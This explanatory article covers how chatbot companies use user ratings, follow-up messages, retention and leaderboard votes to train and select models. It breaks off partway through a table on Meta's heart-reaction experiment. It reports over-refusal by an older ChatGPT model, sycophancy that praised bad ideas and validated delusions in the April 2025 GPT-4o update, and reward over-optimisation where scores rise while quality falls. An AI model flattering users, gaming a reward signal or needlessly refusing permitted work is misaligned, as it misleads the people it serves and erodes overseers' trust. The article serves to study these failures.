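# Why commercial feedback can make chatbots less useful, and how developers can tell

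## How does user feedback reach a deployed chatbot?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies that sell chatbots often replace these models. Much of what they know about whether a new model is better comes from users, who rate answers, repeat requests, complain, and keep using the chatbot or stop. The companies use this information to train models and to decide which one to release.

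A company wants to know how useful its chatbot's answers are, meaning how well each answer serves the user's purpose, as the user would judge it knowing how things turned out. The company can't observe this directly, so it uses user signals, which are anything users do that the company records as evidence of quality. For example, a user can give a thumbs-up as soon as the answer appears, before finding out whether the advice was any good. A chatbot that learns from such signals can therefore get better at earning them without becoming more useful, and sometimes while becoming less useful.

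### Useful, flattering, bland and refused answers

Suppose a nurse pastes her cover letter for a job on a children's ward into a chatbot and asks whether it will get her an interview. A useful chatbot would tell her that the advertisement asks for paediatric experience, which she mentions only in the last line. She may not enjoy reading this, but if she moves the line up and the hospital offers her an interview, she will probably think it was the best answer she could have had.

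A chatbot might instead tell her that the letter is outstanding and that she should send it today. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also counts validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy.

Or the chatbot might advise her to tailor the letter to the role, show enthusiasm and check the spelling. This advice is sound, but it applies to any job application letter. Blandness here means a narrow range of safe, familiar or hedged answers where more specific or varied ones would be more useful.

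A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. If the nurse asks for an invented registration number to cover a qualification she does not hold, the chatbot should refuse, as its developer intends. If it declines to comment on her letter because she mentions giving patients morphine, that is a false refusal (also called over-refusal), since the developer's rules allow the request. A refusal that follows those rules is not false, even if the user resents it.

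These faults do not always occur together. In March 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT‑5.2 Instant model with GPT‑5.3 Instant after users complained of needless refusals and a preachy tone. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), shows answers from both models side by side. When asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, the older model began by saying it would not do calculations for hitting a real target. It then gave the standard formulas for range, height and flight time, explained why air drag dominates at long distances, and offered to work through made-up numbers. The answer was over-cautious and partly a refusal, but an archer could still have used it. The newer model asked for the draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance, and went straight to a worked example.

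In a second pair, the older model's answer is bland but not a refusal. The request was for a short poem about a Philadelphia mailman on his last round. The older model wrote a complete poem on the right subject but ended it by explaining the emotion ("the tenderness of leaving"). The newer one wrote about a stoop with a chipped blue rail and forty years of carrying other people's court summonses. A developer who counts only refusals would find no fault with the first poem. OpenAI picked these pairs to advertise a product, so they don't show how often either fault occurs.

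### What a company can observe

The most familiar signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer, but few people press it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers using a coding assistant inside Google, and found thumbs on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A single press can still send the company the whole conversation. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its page *Is my data used for training*. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that users who have opted out of training can still send feedback, and that doing so shares the whole conversation.

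ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collects votes between answers from competing models. Records of which of two or more answers a person preferred are called preference data. The term also covers choices made by an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers with very similar content. When users are forced to choose between such similar answers, their choice is still recorded as a preference.

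Other signals come from what users type next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for phone wallpaper ideas, then sent the same request again with the word "Best" added. The user was evidently dissatisfied, but the message doesn't show what to change. Some follow-ups are far more informative. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that was told to answer yes or no but replied with a full sentence. The user wrote back, "I said YES or NO only." Follow-up signals are also more plentiful than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, it labeled about 8% of turns positive or negative, most of them negative.

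Conversation length is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone ran to about ten turns, against six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, so a long conversation may mean that the user is struggling. By contrast, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, in training chatbots that play characters, experimented with treating another user message within ten minutes as a sign of a good answer. That interpretation is at least plausible for a product people use for company, but much less so for one they use to fix a spreadsheet.

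Return visits and cancellations provide slower feedback than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts less emphasis on time spent in the product, on the grounds that a short visit often means the user got what they came for. It puts more emphasis on whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and whether they subscribe. These measures reflect usefulness better than those ratings do, because users have had some time to see how the advice worked out. But developers can't tell from a cancelled subscription which answer caused it, or even which month the problem occurred.

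According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not by default train on what business users type or receive, though customers who build on its models can opt in, for instance by giving feedback. Much of what a developer learns from a bank or a hospital therefore comes from complaints to a sales or support team. Such complaints and press coverage don't give the developer a score for each answer, but they can change what its staff decide to measure and fix, as the complaints that preceded GPT‑5.3 Instant did.

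### From a pre-trained model to a reward model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. The model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. It may follow a question with three more, because web pages often list questions together.

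The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, written by people or by other models, until it reliably responds in that form. Lambert estimates in *Training Overview* that the standard recipe when ChatGPT first appeared used about 10,000 examples. More recent recipes use around a million, most of them written by models.

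Examples can teach a format and some basic skills, but it is hard to write down what makes one decent answer better than another. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose a better one. So the developer collects preference data and trains a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

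P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters. As Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

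To train the reward model, the developer assigns a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the chosen answer scored one point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scored one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the recorded choices. The reward model therefore learns only which of the offered answers people tended to pick, so when both answers to a request are wrong, training still favors the chosen one.

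Thumbs ratings and return messages each respond to a single answer rather than compare two, so developers can train a model to predict, from the conversation and the answer, how likely the user is to press thumbs-up or write again. That probability can then serve as the answer's score, just as a preference-based score does.

### Training the chatbot towards a high score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The standard objective has two terms:

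maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. Here x is a request, y is an answer the chatbot in training writes to it, r(x, y) is the score, and E stands for the average over many requests and answers. The second term is a penalty for change. π is the chatbot in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their behaviour differs. It is the average, over answers written by π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under π than under π_ref. If the two models behave identically, it is zero.

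The number β sets how heavily training penalizes change. With β at 0.1, a divergence of 10 carries a penalty of one point, so training will move the model that far only if the average score rises by more than a point. That is a substantial gain on the Bradley–Terry scale, where one point raises an even chance of winning a comparison to 73%. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point to increase reward.

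The reward estimates what people preferred, and the penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, good and bad alike, so neither term measures usefulness. If the model is optimised strongly enough, its reward score can keep rising while its real quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation. The penalty was added largely to delay this, and it does so only by limiting how far the model can change in any direction.

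Commercial training is now more complicated than this outline. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training that combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI judges. In 2025, OpenAI described combining several rewards, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules of behaviour, and liked by users.

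The weights on these rewards matter as much as which rewards are used. An accurate answer might score 1 for correctness and 0 for being liked, while a flattering one scores the reverse. Training favours the accurate answer if correctness has a weight of 0.7 and being liked has 0.3, but it favours the flattering one if those weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, even though the test of correctness stays the same. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in April 2025, when a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make its GPT‑4o model sycophantic.

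Developers can also skip the reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues take a logged answer and have the model compute the probability of each word in it twice, once as normal and once given the user's next message. Training then encourages words that the message made more probable and discourages words that it made less probable. In the yes-or-no example, it discourages the superfluous words after "YES". The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 real conversations, and its score on a test of instruction-following rose from 83.9 to 85.0, with small gains on their other tests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from a different method. Training on what users said in their follow-ups helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Models can clearly learn something from users' messages,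 but how reliably they can do so is unsettled.

### Choosing which version to release

Training produces many candidate models, and the developer has to choose among them. OpenAI describes four kinds of check. Offline evaluations test a candidate's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness on stored prompts. Experienced staff talk to the model and judge it. Safety evaluations can block a launch. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users of the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and patterns of use.

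Developers can use feedback both to train models and to choose which one to release. Some companies use it for only one of these purposes. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, users' preferences may train future models directly or serve only to compare existing ones. Feedback still influences the chatbot when it is used only for comparison. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates without any thumbs-up or thumbs-down data, and by chance some flatter users slightly more than others. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattering answers and the developer releases the candidate that receives the most, the more flattering candidates have an advantage, and they have it again in the next round.

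If developers use the same signal to train a model and to A/B test it, the test is no longer an independent check. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in the test, whether or not its answers have become more useful. Developers need other evidence to tell whether the answers have improved in that way.

User signals can help if the developer uses them to find hard cases and leaves the grading to something else. For GPT‑5.3 Instant, OpenAI collected conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors and measured how often models made things up when tested on them. The new model did so 22.5% less often than earlier ones when it could search the web, and 9.6% less often when it could not. The users' flags only determined which conversations went into the test, so a model could not improve its result by being agreeable.

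Users of the live version generate the conversations, ratings and complaints that developers use to build the next one. People who cancel leave no more ratings, so the next round of training draws on feedback from those who stayed.

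## How well do ratings and usage show what users find useful?

Most of the users who stay do not rate anything either. How far this misleads a company depends on which users keep quiet.

### Who leaves a rating

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations in a week, serving 900 users well and wrongly refusing the other 100. If 5% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up, but only 1% of the refused users press thumbs-down because most of them just close the window, the company receives 45 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. About 98% of the ratings are positive, although the chatbot served only 90% of users well.

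If s is the share of users who were satisfied, u the rate at which satisfied users press thumbs-up, and d the rate at which dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, then:

approval = s·u / (s·u + (1 − s)·d)

Approval equals s only when u and d are the same. In the invented week they differ by a factor of five, which also makes changes in s harder to see. If an update doubles the wrongful refusals to 200, the company receives 40 thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, and approval falls only from 98% to 95%. Approval can also be lower than s. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the refused ones had pressed a button in the original week, approval would have been 64%.

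Rating rates are low but vary between products. Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings in about 2% of conversations with Google's coding assistant. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 1–3% of users give such ratings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users of a public chatbot Meta ran in 2022 gave at least one rating. They gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%.

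Those two figures imply an approval rate of about 54%. But when paid reviewers read a sample of unrated messages, they judged about 82% of them good. Unless the reviewers were far more lenient than the users, the ratings made Meta's chatbot look worse than it was. Individual ratings were still informative, because the reviewers judged liked messages good more often than other messages, and disliked ones much less often. So a company can learn from individual ratings even when the overall approval rate doesn't accurately describe its service.

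Feedback in users' follow-up messages tends to be negative. Positive feedback made up only 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, because satisfied users often just leave. In the Google logs, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. If a company switches from counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reading messages, its users could appear much less satisfied even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

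Liu and colleagues studied users' praise for chatbots in two public collections of conversations. One came from Arena, where people compare models, and the other from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their logs. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When the researchers read these requests, they found users praising the chatbot for answering something improper instead of refusing. Some Arena users were trying to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further.

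Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. This fits the invented week, in which most refused users leave without saying anything, but it could also mean that users knew many of the refusals were justified.

### What complaints and silence leave out

Liu and colleagues got their mixed training results from 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers, giving it the complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. They then fine-tuned small open models on the new answers and used GPT-4 to grade the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users. The table gives the scores of one of these models, Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations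 from the free-access service.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |
| Promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |

On the long questions, the model scored lower after training with the complaint than it had before. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. It is also not always clear what counts as a complaint. In one of their examples of implicit feedback, a user asks for a label on the y-axis of a chart. The first chart may have been poor, or the user may have thought of the label only after seeing it.

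Many dissatisfied users type no complaint. To find out what they were thinking, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose two tasks and worked on each for up to ten minutes with one of 20 models, without knowing which. As they chatted, they wrote notes on why they had sent a message or what they thought of an answer. The researchers collected 10,174 of these notes, which the chatbot never saw.

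About 72% of the reactions were clearly approving. In most of the others, the user found the answer off the point, badly presented, or too broad or narrow. The researchers identified 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes, but only 450 in the users' next messages from the same conversations. One user preparing for a trip abroad thought the chatbot's checklist was generic and ignored the conference they were travelling to, but wrote back only to ask for a structured breakdown.

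Leading AI models could not infer much about users' reactions from transcripts. Jin and colleagues asked three models to infer these reactions from the conversation, including the next message when there was one. An AI judge compared each guess with the user's note and scored the match from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.54, between minimal and partial overlap.

Users' private notes on their unspoken reactions were useful for training, but most of the improvement was available from their messages alone. Jin and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, revise answers that had disappointed users, and then trained it to prefer the revisions. On Arena-Hard, an instruction-following test graded by an AI judge, its style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the revisions drew on users' messages, and to 48.1%, another 4.5 points, when they drew on the notes.

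The researchers acknowledge that having to write notes may have sharpened people's opinions. People also wrote the notes at the time of the conversation, so a user who was delighted with bad travel advice would have recorded that delight before they could find out the advice was bad.

### Approval before the outcome

When people ask for advice about a quarrel, the answer they enjoy may differ from the one that helps them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either backed the narrator or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own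 with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they would be 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the two experiments with imagined disputes. They became less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes.

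The result about participants' intention to come back is a warning for companies that rely on return visits. However, participants stated that intention right after the chat, before they could see whether the advice was good or bad.

Knowing about the flattery may not help users resist it much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in a Stanford University article (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. Yet participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, people who were told that the answer came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than people who were told it came from a person, but it swayed their judgment just as much.

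These experiments are strong evidence that people reward agreement, but weaker evidence that agreement was bad for them. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval, without including a neutral answer. In the live chats, they had only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. They also measured participants' intentions at the end of the session, not whether anyone later regretted the advice.

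Some evidence of regret comes from ordinary use of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to screen 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe distortion of the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

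In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found users who had sent messages Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues could not follow most users beyond a single transcript, and they acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot. Some people want to be told what to do and remain content with it afterwards, so their thumbs-up would accurately reflect what they find useful.

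### Tone and length

Raters also respond to an answer's tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues analysed votes on Arena, where users vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. They used a model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

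Chen and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of an answer shifts the odds of winning when the others stay fixed. The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times those for a very positive tone and for headings (both 0.029). The coefficient for emoji was close to zero. When they adjusted the ranking for all of these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

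Not all of this effect should be treated as bias. A long answer may cover more of the question, and a joke that makes the user laugh has served its purpose. Chen and colleagues had only existing votes, so they could not tell whether voters liked warmth itself or whether better models also write more warmly. Someone would have to show voters the same content in different tones to find out. Still, a developer can easily try to win more votes by making answers longer and more cheerful.

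### When more use means less value

Usage figures avoid some of these problems, because everyone who uses the product contributes to them. But they rest on the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan question this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A considerate host might refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

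Their mathematical model describes someone using a feed of posts or videos. The user has a considered self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive self that sometimes takes over. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v on average. Viewing any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user would like to leave, but with probability p the impulsive self views another item anyway, and may do so again after that one.

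The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So, for a user who chooses to visit:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
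|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull (p = 0.5, q = 0.8) | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull (p = 0.8, q = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| No pull, but longer interest (p = 0, q = 8/9) | 9 | 9 |
| Very strong pull (p = 0.85, q = 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

Two of these rows have sessions of nine items, but one user gains nine times as much as the other. A company that records only session length cannot tell these users apart. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the considered self stays away. As the company increases the pull, its usage figures improve steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that pull is not always bad. If the more tempting content is also more enjoyable on reflection, use and value can rise together up to a point.

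The company in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not by itself solve the problem.

The model fits some chatbots better than others. A feed supplies the next item automatically, but a chatbot user usually has to think of something to type, which probably keeps p low for most tasks. It may be higher for a companion character, or for a chatbot that ends every answer by offering to do one more thing. The model also leaves out users who keep going only because their task is unfinished, which may explain the long, unhappy sessions in the Google logs. In *ThoughtTrace*, users mostly built on their previous request regardless of what they privately thought of the answer, so even a willing next message is poor evidence of satisfaction.

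Behaviour may nevertheless reveal needs that stated opinions miss. Search engines, for example, have long used clicks to improve their results. To test a version of this idea for chatbots, Chang and colleagues paid 59 people to ask chatbots about subjects they had heard of but did not know well, and recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, their gaze. When participants saw two answers side by side, a reward model that had only the text correctly predicted their preference 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time. Training eight chatbots on this second model's predictions improved their answers by 0.35 points on the researchers' quality measure, compared with 0.12 when they were trained on the text-only model's predictions.

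So behaviour contains information that the text of an answer lacks. But Chang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct when it matched the preference the participant stated on the spot. This kind of test cannot uncover needs that stated preferences miss. The participants were also new to their subjects, so they often would not have known whether the answer they preferred was right.

Nam and colleagues measured the tone of developers' messages to an assistant over four weeks, then checked who was still using it in the next four. Developers who sounded happier were more likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. Tone may still be useful, since developers have many reasons to keep or drop a tool, but a company cannot use tone to confirm what it infers from continued use, or the reverse.

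Neither study asked users, once they knew how things had turned out, whether the answer had helped. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform can learn a good deal about its content by combining data on users' behaviour with even a small amount of other data. For a chatbot, the obvious way to get that other data is to ask a sample of users some weeks later whether the answer helped.

### Public leaderboards

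Journalists and AI companies closely follow the ranking Arena publishes from its votes, so a high place on it is good advertising. Many voters are there to compare models rather than to get something done, and they vote as soon as they have read the answers. Their votes are therefore at least as susceptible to tone and length as ratings inside a product.

Companies can also choose which of their models the public sees ranked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names, then published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for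 Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Testing many versions of a model can raise a company's score even if the versions are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so some versions will score higher than they deserve by luck, and the company can publish the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them.

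Arena correctly replied that each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a company that can pick the best of many scores benefits from this noise. If the margin is a 95% interval, the highest score among 27 identical copies of a model would be about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree most about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently. In one place they give a gain of roughly 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of roughly 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive after release. Arena has the better argument about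 the part of the gain that comes from luck, because new votes do remove it.

Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in if the company has tested more than ten versions in parallel.

New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena considers picking the higher scorer a benefit of the system because it helps developers find their best model. This is true if people vote for the more useful version. If one version wins because it is wordier or more cheerful, new voters will probably prefer it too.

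Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data mixtures containing different shares of Arena conversations. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that this does not show the models would have gained as much with human voters, because Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge.

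## What happened when companies trained chatbots on live user signals?

Training on an imperfect signal usually helps at first. A chatbot that rambles and misses the question will improve if it learns to earn more thumbs-up. The damage comes later, when the easy improvements are gone and the remaining ways to earn thumbs-up have less to do with usefulness.

### How a score can keep rising while quality falls

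To find where over-optimisation begins, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and having people rate each one is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. Finally, they trained a language model to score highly with one of the smaller reward models, the proxy, and used the large one to check whether the language model's answers were really improving.

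They measured how far training had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. With reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The proxy score did not peak, and eventually rose roughly in proportion to d. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and a proxy score equal to d.

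| Distance from starting model (d) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.1 |

True reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5. Between distances of 4 and 12, the proxy score triples while nearly all of the improvement in true reward disappears, so a developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop.

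Part of the gap between the two columns is due to chance. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the proxy happens to overrate it, and training favours both kinds. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy made only simple random errors, true reward would lag behind the score but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to training that pushes the model towards answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the preference data, the proxy learns to reward length, even when answers are already far too long.

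Larger reward models and more preference data both delayed the fall. At any distance from the starting model, true reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty's effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting new preference data as the model changes looks more promising. If the developer covers a distance of 8 in four equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, true reward in the example reaches 5.8 instead of 1.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it.

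*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise that reward by only about 40%.

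All these experiments leave out a second problem, that raters can be wrong, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Their experiments treated the raters' judgments as correct by definition. Real users sometimes misjudge answers, so a chatbot can get worse even when its reward model predicts their ratings perfectly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The release finished the next day, and users were soon posting examples of extravagant praise from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, chose as his favourite one from a Reddit user who had proposed a business selling excrement on a stick. According to the user, ChatGPT called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

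The new model also encouraged anger and rash decisions, and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit this behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally found no problems, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test's measures included thumbs ratings, which were also used in training, so it was not an independent check.

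Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not specifically told them to look for. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

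The explanation is plausible, but the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward.

The trouble began before April. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the same investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it would be wrong to attribute all these cases to it.

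OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than return visits. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the New York Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but OpenAI overruled them because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

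### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Meta AI assistant that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. Users can add a heart to any message but do so for only about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart. They combined its score with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

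| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

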